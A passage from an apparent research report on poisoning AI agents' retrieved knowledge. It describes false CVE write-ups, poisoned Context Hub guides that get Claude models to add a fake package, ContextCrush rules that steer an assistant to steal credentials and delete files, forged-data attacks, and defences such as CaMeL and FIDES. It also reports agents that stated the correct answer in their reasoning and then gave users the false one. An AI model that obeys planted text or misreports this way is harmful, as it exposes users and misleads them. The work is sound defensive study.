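The researchers then used 11 real vulnerabilities from the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Like the post about the default settings, most of the false claims about these vulnerabilities concerned a protective feature that supposedly stood in the attacker's way. The table shows how often Opus 4.6 adopted the false claims.

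| Software | Year in the CVE list | What the model could draw on | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j, Spring, Jenkins | 2021 to 2024 | Plentiful material in its training | 0% in all three cases |
| React, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, Windows Server Update Services, OpenSSL, Apache Tika | 2025 | No training on the flaw itself | 100% in all seven cases |
| Redis | 2025 | No training on the flaw, but detailed knowledge of Redis | 0% |

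The agent rejected the false claim about Log4j but adopted the one about React. Programmers have written about the Log4j flaw since 2021, and the model had learned enough from them to contradict the document. Severity does not explain the split, because both flaws have the maximum score of 10. Nor does the kind of claim, because the false claim about Log4j concerned the Java runtime, an outside component like those in several of the recent cases.

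Redis is the most informative case. Its flaw was as new to Opus 4.6 as the other seven, and an earlier model generation had adopted the false claim about it. Opus 4.6 rejected the claim, citing specific knowledge of how Redis confines Lua scripts. Apparently, a model can resist a falsehood about a flaw it doesn't know if it knows the surrounding software well.

Park and colleagues call the attacker's best situation an information monopoly. The false document is then the only evidence on a point, because the agent has no local files that contradict it, no relevant training and no second document. Agents consistently adopted runtime-dependent claims under a full monopoly, adopted fewer under moderate competition, and adopted none when they had strong counter-evidence. However much has been written about a library, a single false document is therefore enough if nobody else has yet covered the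 one point that determines the agent's decision. These results do not show how often such gaps occur beyond the first hours after a disclosure.

### Two remedies and their limits

Verification prompting needs fewer resources than the other remedy that Park and colleagues tried. They instructed the agent to separate claims it could verify using the available files from claims it could not. In five challenges with runtime-dependent claims, this instruction reduced adoption of those claims from 100 per cent to zero in four challenges and to about zero in the fifth. The agent marked the false claims as unverified and returned to a strategy based on the source code.

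This result supports the view but also complicates it. The prompt gave the agent no new evidence, so the agent still could not refute the false claims, yet it stopped relying on them. An agent therefore adopts a claim it cannot refute only if it also tends to treat unrefuted claims as true, and a developer can change that tendency.

More general advice seems to help less. Schlichtkrull tested Grok 3 with its official instructions, which tell the model not to trust sources blindly and to do its own research. The model relayed 65 per cent of the misleading documents with those lines and 70 per cent without them. Park and colleagues attribute their success to sorting claims, which is more demanding than an instruction to be careful.

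With multi-source retrieval, the agent fetches several documents and compares them. Park and colleagues report that this "substantially" reduced adoption of false claims when correct documents were available, but give no figure. It works because agents often adopt a false claim when they have seen no competing one.

Both remedies fail under an information monopoly. If nobody has published a correct account, a wider search returns more unreliable documents, several of which the attacker may have written. Methods that combine sources and are mathematically guaranteed to withstand a few poisoned texts have the same problem, since they also need some accurate texts. Verification prompting still makes the agent cautious, but it doesn't reveal the right answer. In the five challenges, the agent could fall back on source code that contained the real flaw. The Tuesday agent would label the claim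 about the default settings as unverified but still not know whether the servers were exposed.

The agent would then have to act without knowing, or leave the decision to someone else. Park and colleagues recommend that an agent treat any plan that rests on a single uncheckable claim as provisional, and that the system look for more evidence or ask a person. They also consider restricting agents to established sources. This would be acceptable for Log4j, which has mature guidance, but would leave the Tuesday agent with almost nothing to read. They warn that attackers could adapt, for instance by imitating official advisories or by making an uncheckable claim look as though the local code supports it, but they did not test such attacks.

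### How much weight the study can bear

The levels match adoption partly because Park and colleagues assigned them to the real vulnerabilities based in part on whether the agent had adopted the claim. They also describe Level 3 claims as those that all tested models adopt. When Opus 4.6 rejected the claim about Redis, the researchers classed it as Level 2, so they treated a result that might have counted against the boundary as an example of it. In a proper test, someone would sort the claims before any agent read them. The boundary is still a reasonable explanation of these results, but they don't show that it can predict new ones.

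This objection does not apply to the raw contrast between old and new flaws, because the date of a flaw does not depend on what the agent did. The agent adopted the false claim for seven of the eight recent flaws and for none of the older ones. If adoption were unrelated to age, this would happen by chance about once in 41 times. That is decent evidence from a small sample, although the researchers chose the cases and wrote the false claims themselves.

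The percentages also suggest more precision than the study offers. Park and colleagues do not say how many runs lie behind each figure, and if there was one run per case, "100 per cent" describes a single run. They also do not report how the agent did on the same tasks without a false write-up. That comparison is needed to measure harm, because an agent that would have missed the flaw anyway lost little by adopting the claim. It is hardly needed to measure adoption, since an agent cannot depend on a claim it never read.

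Challenge dh-47 appears on both sides of the boundary. In the end-to-end run, the agent found local code that contradicted the write-up and rejected it. Yet the comparison between models lists the same challenge as adopted, and the test of verification prompting classes its claim as runtime-dependent, with 100 per cent adoption before the prompt. This is consistent with the formula if the agent inspected different material in each setting, but then nobody can determine a claim's level from its content alone. To know its exposure, a company would have to know which files its agent will open.

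Withholding the correct write-ups also limits the conclusion. All 23 results in the comparison between models came from an information monopoly, which the researchers created where none existed. The results show what agents do under a monopoly, but not how often an attacker obtains one. Outside the laboratory, the agent may also retrieve a vendor's notice or an analyst's test. In the *PoisonedRAG* experiments, competition from four genuine texts roughly halved the attack's success rate.

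Park and colleagues also used a single agent design, and none of their agents looked up the exact version of a component or probed the running software. Claims at Level 3 are therefore claims that these agents did not check, and the researchers accept that agents which can do these things might be able to check some of them.

*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case with a different kind of agent. These agents consulted a knowledge graph, a database that records how the parts of a large program connect. The researchers added an entry for a nonexistent function that supposedly cleaned dangerous input. This attack requires write access to the database, which an ordinary publisher would not have. When asked directly whether the program was safe from a common attack on databases, nine models accepted the false entry in all 269 completed trials. The researchers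 then gave three of the models a second tool, which searched the source code and found no such function. Acceptance fell to zero for two of them and to 25 per cent for the third, in about ten trials each.

A second tool had in effect moved the claim from Level 3 to Level 1. This supports the view's main idea, that access to evidence matters, but it also suggests that the boundaries of Level 3 are not fixed. Some claims will stay there because nobody can safely test them by attacking a live server, or because the vendor keeps the code secret. Agents could check others if they had better tools.

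Acceptance in these experiments also depended on the set-up. When the researchers asked three of the models for an open-ended security analysis instead of a yes or no, acceptance dropped to 3, 7 and 55 per cent. The three models that faced crude forgeries with suspicious names never accepted them. The adoption rates therefore reflect one way of setting the task and competent attackers, since Park and colleagues had refined their write-ups in pilot rounds.

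### When agents adopt what they could check

Agents sometimes adopt false claims even on questions they can answer correctly on their own, which contradicts the view that they adopt only what they cannot check. Luo and colleagues' tests show this, as do experiments with agents that use tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 14 models with 418 factual questions. The agents searched the web for answers, and another model rewrote the results to support a plausible wrong answer. The agents gave that wrong answer 68 per cent of the time overall, and 56.4 per cent of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. For example, all 14 models correctly named the dog Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they did not search, but several named a monkey called Albert II after reading the altered results.

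Some of these results fit the Verification Boundary. Adoption was higher for facts that change quickly, which models are less likely to know, and resistance varied a good deal between models, as Level 2 would suggest. But the researchers also gave the agents a tool for running code and falsified the numbers it returned for arithmetic problems. The GPT models could solve about nine in ten of these problems unaided, yet they reported the false number for about half or more of the ones they could solve. They could have checked the tool by doing the arithmetic themselves, but often they either did not check or did not act on what they found.

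It is less clear why a model fails to use what it knows, but order seems to matter. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence in front of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4 per cent. When each model's own answer came before the false sentence in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1 and 84 per cent. In this order, models were also less likely to follow the false sentence on well-known subjects than on obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick followed it 84.6 per cent of the time on obscure subjects and 53.8 per cent on famous ones. When the false sentence came first, fame made almost no difference for most of the models.

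These were short questions with no tools, and a model could reasonably treat a sentence supplied by the user as something to use. Still, the results suggest that models resist false claims better once something has prompted them to recall what they know. That may be why Opus 4.6 resisted the false claim about Log4j so firmly. The agent has to recall how a famous flaw works to plan an attack on it, and what it recalls contradicts the document. Nobody has tested this explanation on security agents.

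Prompts that ask for verification have had mixed results in these other settings. Yang, Song and colleagues found that such prompts reduced adoption with all three tools they tested and largely preserved accuracy when the tools were honest. The second finding matters because Park and colleagues did not report whether their prompt also made the agent ignore true write-ups. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, by contrast, told their agents to verify every tool response independently and saw no effect. The models acknowledged the instruction and then accepted the false entry, most likely because they had only one tool and so nothing to verify it with. Asking the models to reconsider their evidence critically did not help either, because they then objected to clean data exactly as often as to poisoned data, in 73 to 100 per cent of trials depending on the model.

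Agents can also fail to act on their own checks. Yang, Song and colleagues found cases in which an agent questioned a tool's output in the reasoning it wrote before answering, even stated the correct answer there, and then gave the user the false one, usually without a warning. The agent had already done the checking that Schlichtkrull asks for, so a developer who adds a fact-checking step also has to make the agent's next action depend on the result.

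## The view that knowledge should be managed like a software dependency

Schlichtkrull, like Park and colleagues, leaves it to the agent to judge a document after retrieving it. Writers from software security tend to want earlier control, over which documents an agent can retrieve. Programming teams already control libraries this way by listing the ones they use, fixing the versions, checking who published them and removing any that turn out to be bad. On this view, documents that can change what a system does, as libraries can, should be managed the same way.

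### Why a document might count as a dependency

A team vets a library because its authors gain influence over every program that includes it. An agent gives similar influence to whoever wrote the documents it retrieves. Snyk, a company that sells security tools to developers, illustrates this with a finance agent that finds and connects to new services while it works. When the agent installs a connector, it also reads the connector's description and usage hints and treats them as trusted. Snyk argues that an agent's dependencies, unlike traditional ones, can ship instructions as well as code, and that these instructions can affect how the agent reasons and which tools it uses. A team that pins only the connector's code leaves the description and hints unpinned.

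Yang and colleagues go further, concluding that in an agent's supply chain "context is code". They describe their Man-in-the-Environment, the adversary who plants deceptive material for agents to find, as a "runtime supplier". On this view, the wikis, forums and repositories that the agent reads are like an upstream vendor that has turned malicious. Like a bad package that nobody has installed, the planted material does nothing until an agent retrieves it. The adversary may want the agent to drift from the user's goals without triggering safeguards, leak confidential information, or write malicious content back into places where other agents will read it.

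Yang and colleagues equate context with code because an agent can treat a passive document as an instruction. They also point out that an agent takes whatever text or tool seems most likely to fit. For tools, they propose replacing this with registries that match each request to a cryptographically verified provider, so that an attacker could not get a tool chosen simply by writing the most appealing description. They report no test of this proposal.

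The comparison with software dependencies is loose, because a false document does harm only if the model accepts it. Software controls also mostly verify that a file is the one its publisher released. That is often enough for a library, because the team can test that exact file before relying on it. It is less useful for a write-up about a new flaw, which the team is reading because it has not yet been able to test the claim.

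### What each control becomes

| Control | In software | For retrieved knowledge | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A bill of materials lists every component | A list of permitted sources, and a log of the documents each task retrieved | Reliance on sources that nobody chose |
| Pinned versions with hashes | The installer accepts only the exact file that the team chose | The agent reads a stored copy, and the runtime checks its hash | Changes made after the team approved the document |
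| Signed provenance | A signed record shows who built the package and from what | A signed record shows who wrote, edited and converted the document | Impersonation, and tampering on the way to the agent |
| Registry review | People or scanners examine uploads | Maintainers examine documents before agents can search them | Hidden text, suspicious commands, falsehoods that a reviewer can recognise |
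| Waiting period | The installer ignores very recent releases | The retriever ignores very recent documents | Falsehoods that other readers soon expose |
| Recall and tracing | An advisory names the bad versions, and owners look for them in their inventories | The corpus drops the document, and its owner looks for the decisions that used it | Further harm from a document already known to be false |

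The inventory is the hardest part to carry over, since nobody can list the documents an agent will use before it searches. *Agentic AI and the Software Supply Chain* proposes a "Context Bill of Materials" that tracks dependencies at runtime, because persistent memory, tool selection and messages between agents keep changing what the agent depends on. Such a list would grow while the agent works, so it would be more useful for recording sources than for blocking them in advance. In the Tuesday example, it could still show a supervisor that the repair's low priority is based on a single blog post.

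Pinning is easier where an organisation owns the corpus. DZone's *Supply Chain Security for Prompts and Tools* suggests shipping an agent as a signed release and having the runtime refuse any unsigned or unapproved configuration. Each release has a fixed version and includes the prompt templates, permitted tools and retrieval settings. Every item has an owner, a content hash and a review policy. This would stop someone from quietly pointing the agent at a different index. It would not necessarily reveal a new document inside an approved index, though, because the retrieval settings would stay the same. To detect that, the team would have to hash the documents too.

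A company could pin its own repair manuals. On the open web, a hash can only prove afterwards what a page contained. Pinning also preserves mistakes. If the vendor corrects its advisory on Tuesday afternoon, an agent with a pinned copy will keep reading the morning's version until somebody updates the copy.

Software teams have two well-known frameworks for signed provenance. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a producer can show where and how it built a package. In-toto has each party in the production process sign a statement of what it did, so a user can check that the right parties carried out the right steps. Documents also go through several steps. After the author publishes a page, one program strips out the formatting, another cuts the text into passages, and the retriever indexes them. The author's hash matches the original page but not the passage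 the agent reads, so a complete record would need a signed statement for each conversion.

Yang and colleagues want such records to also cover what happens inside the agent. A model can lose a text's label when it paraphrases the text, so they call for a tamper-proof ledger that tracks data from retrieval to action. But they do not think verified components are enough. Bills of materials and lists of approved tools establish that a tool is genuine, but a misled agent can still do harm with it, as the Tuesday agent does with the company's ticketing system. Similarly, a signature on the false post would identify its author without showing that the post is true.

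Waiting periods would hamper the Tuesday agent the most. Some package managers can ignore a release until it has been public for a set number of days, which gives other people time to discover that it is malicious. With documents, a delay protects the agent only if somebody contradicts the document in the meantime and the agent finds the contradiction. With a week's delay, the agent would see almost nothing about the new flaw. The company could exempt the vendor from the delay, but the vendor has so far published only a short notice. Waiting periods suit material that changes slowly, such as programming tutorials, because an agent loses little by reading last month's version.

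### The Context Hub audit

Context Hub is a working example of a registry for knowledge. This open-source tool gives coding agents documentation on APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. The AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced it by asking whether coding agents should have their own Stack Overflow, the site where programmers answer each other's questions. It attracted thousands of stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, published more than 1,000 documents and let agents annotate them for other agents. In March 2026, the developer Mickey Shmueli tested what a poisoned document in Context Hub could do and described the results in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*.

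A contributor submits a document on GitHub as a pull request, a proposal to change the project's files. If a maintainer merges the request, the document goes to the servers that distribute the collection. When an agent asks for the document, a local program passes the text into the agent's context through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Shmueli found no check on the contributor's identity, no filtering of the content and no integrity check on the delivered copy, so the maintainer's decision was the only barrier.

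Shmueli wrote two poisoned guides, one for Plaid Link, which connects apps to bank accounts, and one for the better-known Stripe Checkout, which handles payments. In each guide, he presented a nonexistent package as a normal part of the setup and told the agent to make it a requirement in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing guidelines that the coding agent Claude Code reads in later sessions. He used Context Hub's own software to serve the guides from a local disk to agents in an isolated container, and did not upload them.

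He ran three of Anthropic's Claude models at four levels of reasoning effort, ten times with each guide, for a total of 240 runs. After each run, a script searched the project's files for the exact name of the fake package. The table gives the number of runs out of 40.

| Guide | Outcome | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid Link | Fake package in the dependency list and code | 40 | 21 | 0 |
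| Plaid Link | Fake package in CLAUDE.md | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Plaid Link | Warning to the user | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| Stripe Checkout | Fake package in the dependency list and code | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Stripe Checkout | Fake package in CLAUDE.md | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Stripe Checkout | Warning to the user | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Haiku, the smallest model, added the package every time and never warned the user. Sonnet sometimes flagged the package as suspicious and added it anyway, so its warnings were not a reliable safeguard. Sonnet did better at higher effort settings. It added the package to the project's dependencies in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower settings and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. Higher effort did not help Opus with the Stripe guidelines, where it wrote the package's name into CLAUDE.md in five of 20 runs at the lower settings and ten of 20 at the higher ones.

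Developers usually share CLAUDE.md with the rest of the project, so other developers' agents read the false requirement without consulting Context Hub. If an attacker registers the missing package name in a public registry, the next routine installation runs the attacker's code. Yang and colleagues describe a related attack, "hallucination squatting", in which the attacker registers package names that models tend to invent. In Shmueli's version, the attacker doesn't have to predict which name a model will invent, because the document supplies it.

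Shmueli has an interest in the result because he develops LAP, a rival to Context Hub that compiles documentation from official API specifications and accepts no community contributions. He discloses this, published the transcripts and counted the results with a script, so there is little reason to doubt the totals. His experimental design affects them more. He instructed the agent in the system prompt always to consult Context Hub before writing code and to follow the set-up steps in the documentation. The rates therefore apply to agents instructed to trust the source, and an agent with neutral instructions might have done better.

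However, that prompt was close to normal use. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *context-hub* (2026), a May 2026 audit of Context Hub's own skill for agents, noted that the skill tells the agent to treat fetched documentation as an authority. The audit listed this as an opening for indirect prompt injection, but passed the skill with a risk level of "safe". Such a review provides little information about documents that contributors add later.

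The guides also mixed false facts with instructions. The claim that payment code needs a certain package is the kind of falsehood Park and colleagues studied, while an order to edit the project's guidelines is closer to prompt injection. The audit can't separate the effects of the two. The script also matches only the package's name, so it can't distinguish a line in CLAUDE.md that recommends the package from one that warns against it, though Shmueli reports that Opus documented it as a dependency. He attributes the difference between the Plaid and Stripe results partly to familiarity, since a fake package may seem more plausible among Stripe's many real ones. But the guides also differed in structure, and he treats the comparison only as an observation.

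The runs also skipped the step in which a maintainer would have to accept the guide. Shmueli's evidence about that step comes from the project's public record. Documentation requests were often merged within hours, and some core team members merged their own, but three contributions that fixed security problems had received no review. According to SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks*, he saw no automated scanning for commands or package names, but said he could not be certain what happened internally. This suggests weak screening but doesn't establish how often a poisoned guide would be accepted.

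The case also shows that some software controls would help more than others. One of the unreviewed contributions would have added content integrity checks, but these would only have confirmed that an agent had received the guide the maintainer merged, even if it was poisoned. Signed provenance would have helped somewhat more. Contributors could label their own documents as official, and Shmueli wants them to prove control of the relevant web domain instead, so that only Stripe could publish an official Stripe guide. That would not protect unofficial guides, which are much of the reason for having a community registry.

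Review would probably have helped most. Anyone who looked up the package would have found that it did not exist, and a scanner could easily do this for every document. An attacker could respond by registering the name first, which would leave the scanner to judge whether the package was trustworthy. Even so, package names are unusually easy to check because there is a public list to compare them with, whereas there is no such list for the claim that a library's default settings block an attack.

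### ContextCrush

Context7 is a similar service from Upstash, with about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million downloads. It let library maintainers attach "custom rules", notes that help AI assistants interpret the documentation. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Noma Labs found Context7 delivered these rules to agents exactly as written. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library, add malicious rules and wait for developers to ask about it.

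In the researchers' demonstration, the rules led a coding assistant to collect files that often contain passwords, send their contents to the attacker and delete files from the developer's machine. This was prompt injection, since the rules contained instructions for the assistant. It is relevant to knowledge supply chains because the instructions came through a documentation service that developers had chosen to trust. The researchers also warned that attackers could manipulate the popularity rankings and trust scores that users rely on to judge a library. An allowlist based on those scores would be open to the same manipulation.

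Noma Labs disclosed the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that sanitises the custom rules and adds other safeguards. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in a real attack. Sanitising the rules removes malicious instructions, but it would not catch a false statement in the documentation itself.

### Recalling a bad document

The flaw in Context7 appeared in the US government's vulnerability database on 18 August, almost six months after the fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) covers Context7 up to version 2.1.2 and lists a severity score of 6.4 out of 10, or medium, from the security company VulnCheck. A company that keeps an inventory of its software can search that inventory for the affected versions and update them.

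Poisoned documents have no equivalent of the CVE list. That list covers flaws in products, so it can include a flaw in the service that delivered a false guide, but not the guide itself. A site can delete the document, but that doesn't notify the people who relied on it.

An organisation could build part of a recall system for its own agents. Each time the Tuesday agent retrieved a passage, the runtime would record the address, a hash of the text, the task, and any report or ticket the agent then produced. When the company learned on Thursday that the post was false, it could look up the hash to find the Tuesday task, and from there the lowered priority, the mistaken report, and the agent that read the report on Wednesday. The report would need its own identifier, because otherwise the company could trace the false post only as far as the knowledge base.

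Such a log records everything an agent read, including documents it did not rely on. If every search returns five passages, a widely retrieved document will appear in the history of many tasks that it did not affect. The company could rerun the important tasks without the document and see which results change. This would cost money and give imperfect answers, since a model's output can vary from run to run anyway, but it would shorten the list of decisions a person has to check.

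Researchers name these measures more often than they test them. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents, published up to July 2026. The safeguards it lists include removing poisoned material from a corpus, cleaning memories, rolling back dependencies and notifying those affected downstream. Across all types of attack, it counts 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had directly assessed only 278 of these links (42 per cent), and strong protection was uncommon even among those.

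### What official guidance asks for

OWASP divides the subject among several entries in its list of risks for agents. According to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, the supply-chain entry covers compromised third-party agents, tools, plugins, registries and update channels. The recommended controls are familiar to software teams and include an inventory of AI components, curated registries, and signatures on prompts and tool definitions. A separate entry covers corrupted memories and RAG stores. A false blog post that an agent reads once and doesn't store fits best under a third entry, goal hijacking, which includes "poisoned content" that redirects an agent's plans. The guidance therefore covers the danger, but its supply-chain controls apply mainly to the components around the agent, not to what the agent reads.

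OWASP's older list, for applications built on language models, is more specific. Its entry *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* says that an organisation must validate all documents before adding them to a RAG knowledge base. It recommends tools that detect hidden text, and gives the example of a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV. This amounts to registry review for documents, but it assumes that somebody adds documents to a collection, which does not happen when an agent searches the open web. Tools that detect hidden text would also miss the false post in the Tuesday example, because it contains none.

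OWASP (2026) published a new edition of this list on 3 August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* compares the two editions and finds that the entry on vectors and embeddings kept the same scope but fell from eighth place to ninth. The supply-chain entry fell from third to fourth and now includes "artifact-trust failure".

Government bodies make a similar distinction. NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers RAG knowledge-base poisoning under indirect prompt injection, while its discussion of supply chains covers training data and models. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, lists RAG poisoning separately from supply-chain compromise. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners come closer to the dependency view in *AI Data Security*, their joint guidance of May 2025. They ask organisations to track where data came from, check it with hashes and sign trusted revisions.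 The guidance covers data used to train and operate AI systems, but its main examples of poisoning involve large training sets collected from the web.

Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* that the security frameworks from NIST and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC need extending for systems built on language models. These frameworks tell an organisation to identify its assets, protect them, detect attacks, respond and recover. Identifying the assets is already a problem when an agent searches the open web.

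OWASP's newest material focuses more on what happens after an agent has been misled. In the 2026 list, "Excessive Agency", the risk of giving a system too much power to act, rose from sixth place to third. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help organisations enforce limits on agents while they run. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said security should be based on the assumption that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled", with enforceable controls on what these systems can access, decide and do.

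## The view that the remedy is to limit what unverified text can cause

Another view starts from Wilson's assumption that attackers will sometimes fool an AI system. Its supporters doubt that an agent, or the people who maintain a corpus, can reliably tell good text from bad. They accept that an agent will read some hostile text, and want to build the system so that this text can do little harm.

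The poor record of filters supports this view. An attacker who knows how a filter works can rewrite the attack to pass it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments by Nasr and colleagues on defences that depend on how a model reads the text. Early reports had put the success rate of attacks against them near zero, but it rose above 90 per cent once attackers adapted. False claims are even harder to filter because they look much like true ones.

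### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The idea grew out of work on indirect prompt injection, which Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. The paper showed that an attacker could take over someone else's assistant by placing text on a web page. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, followed instructions on a page even though the text was invisible to human visitors. The researchers compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

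Some of their attacks produced false information, such as a prompt that made Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The prompt was a command, but the harm would come from a reader believing the answer. The researchers warned of this danger in medical, financial and legal research. They demonstrated the attacks with examples and did not measure success rates.

In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern as a defence. As *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains, a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text directly. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools and can only return values. Text on a hostile web page can therefore mislead the quarantined model but cannot instruct the privileged model.

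Two systems from 2025 build on this pattern. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL checks individual tool calls based on where their data came from. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), uses a planner that chooses one step at a time. It hides a tool's result from the planner only when that result is less trusted than what the planner has already read.

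### Following the labels through one task

Both systems use taint tracking, which labels untrusted data and carries the label over to anything derived from it. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to look up a hotel in Paris and reserve a room if the hotel is rated above 4.

| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request enters the planner's context | Trusted |
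| 2 | The planner calls a tool to fetch the hotel's ratings and reviews | Trusted, because only the request led to this call |
| 3 | FIDES stores the result and shows the planner only a placeholder | Untrusted |
| 4 | The quarantined model reads the reviews and writes a summary, which FIDES also stores | Untrusted |
| 5 | The quarantined model answers whether the rating is above 4 | Untrusted, but only a yes or no |
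| 6 | The planner opens that answer and asks to reserve the room | The policy decides |

FIDES checks its policy after the planner asks for a tool and before the tool runs. Write T for trusted and U for untrusted. The symbol ⊔ combines two labels and gives U if either of them is U. A call with arguments a₁ to aₙ may go ahead only if

ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) = T

Here ℓ(call) is the label of the context in which the planner decided to make the call. Under this rule, FIDES refuses the reservation because the planner has read an answer that came from untrusted reviews. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser rule that lets the agent complete the hotel task. It accepts a yes or no from untrusted text, since the text can then pass only one bit of information to the planner.

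Suppose one review contains an instruction to send the user's private emails to a stranger. The planner doesn't read the instruction. If the quarantined model follows it, no email is sent, because that model has no email tool. If the planner opens the full review, its context becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks any later reservation or payment. A second policy protects confidential data by recording who may read each item and blocking its release to anyone else.

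CaMeL's program for this task would check whether the rating is above 4 and, if so, reserve the room. The hotel's name and the dates come from the user, so a system that labels only values might miss that an untrusted rating determined whether to book. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a plan sends 1 or 0 depending on a private answer. The answer leaks even though neither number carries a label. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds such gaps in CaMeL, which doesn't taint assignments in a branch it never runs.

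### Security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, with injected commands that try to divert the agent. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary planner. With policy checks, none succeeded against either the ordinary planner or FIDES. The table shows the percentage of tasks each planner completed without attacks.

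| Planner | Model | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy | GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policy | GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy | GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Ordinary, no policy | o1 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| FIDES, with policy | o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Hiding untrusted data reduces the performance lost to the policy in most settings, and a better model reduces it further. Costa and colleagues call the remaining loss modest, which is fair for office work but not for banking, where protection lowered the o1 agent's performance by 40 percentage points. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the dual-LLM pattern in general cannot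 handle tasks in which untrusted data specifies the steps. A security agent faces this problem when it applies repair steps from a public advisory.

The zero also depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which a company would not know in advance. They also did not adapt the attacks to the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation* tried adaptive attacks on Progent, which checks an agent's actions against written rules, and their success rate stayed low, at 2.6 per cent compared with 4.2 per cent before. The result is preliminary, with a sample of three, and the test did not include CaMeL.

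Researchers extended these systems in 2026. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which tracks taint through both models and conventional software, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts the dual-LLM pattern to agents that operate a computer. Its design restricts how the planner can use the quarantined model and adds redundant checks, but it does not add data-flow policies.

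These systems limit what an attacker can make an agent do, but the attacker can still lead it to false conclusions. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, an injection in a dual-LLM agent cannot add a tool call. It can only make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls this the data-flow variant of prompt injection, in which the agent still appears to be doing the right task. An attacker who plants a false security write-up only needs the agent's answer to be wrong.

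### Forged data

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that forge data without changing the agent's task. These attacks work if the model mistakes untrusted text for trusted information, such as the name of a comment's author or the agent's own record of what it has done, whereas a forged command works if the model mistakes untrusted text for an instruction.

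Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a discussion thread. An attacker posts a comment that imitates the format the agent's tool uses to list comments. The tool correctly returns one comment by a stranger, but the model sees a second one that appears to come from the maintainer. The agent then runs the attacker's command as if it were the maintainer's fix. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable to this attack. All three also merged malicious code into a project after reading a forged record of a code review that never happened.

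The web agents Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser clicked on the wrong part of a page because a fake product review imitated the labels the agents used for buttons. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it gave each button a random label that an attacker could not predict. Choi and colleagues reported the flaws before submitting the paper, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged them.

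The researchers then ran 108 forged-data attacks in AgentDojo, using GPT-5.2, and 49.1 per cent succeeded. Forged commands succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against the same agent with no added defence, so newer models have become much better at ignoring forged commands. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack, where the paper gives a number.

| Defence | How it works | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
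|---|---|---|---|
| None added | | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected commands | 50.0% | – |
| AlignmentCheck | A model checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% | – |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then carries out the plan | 40.7% | – |
| Random field names | Makes the data format hard to imitate | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL without policies | Separates the two models only | 25.0% | – |
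| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks data and checks policies | 23.1% | – |
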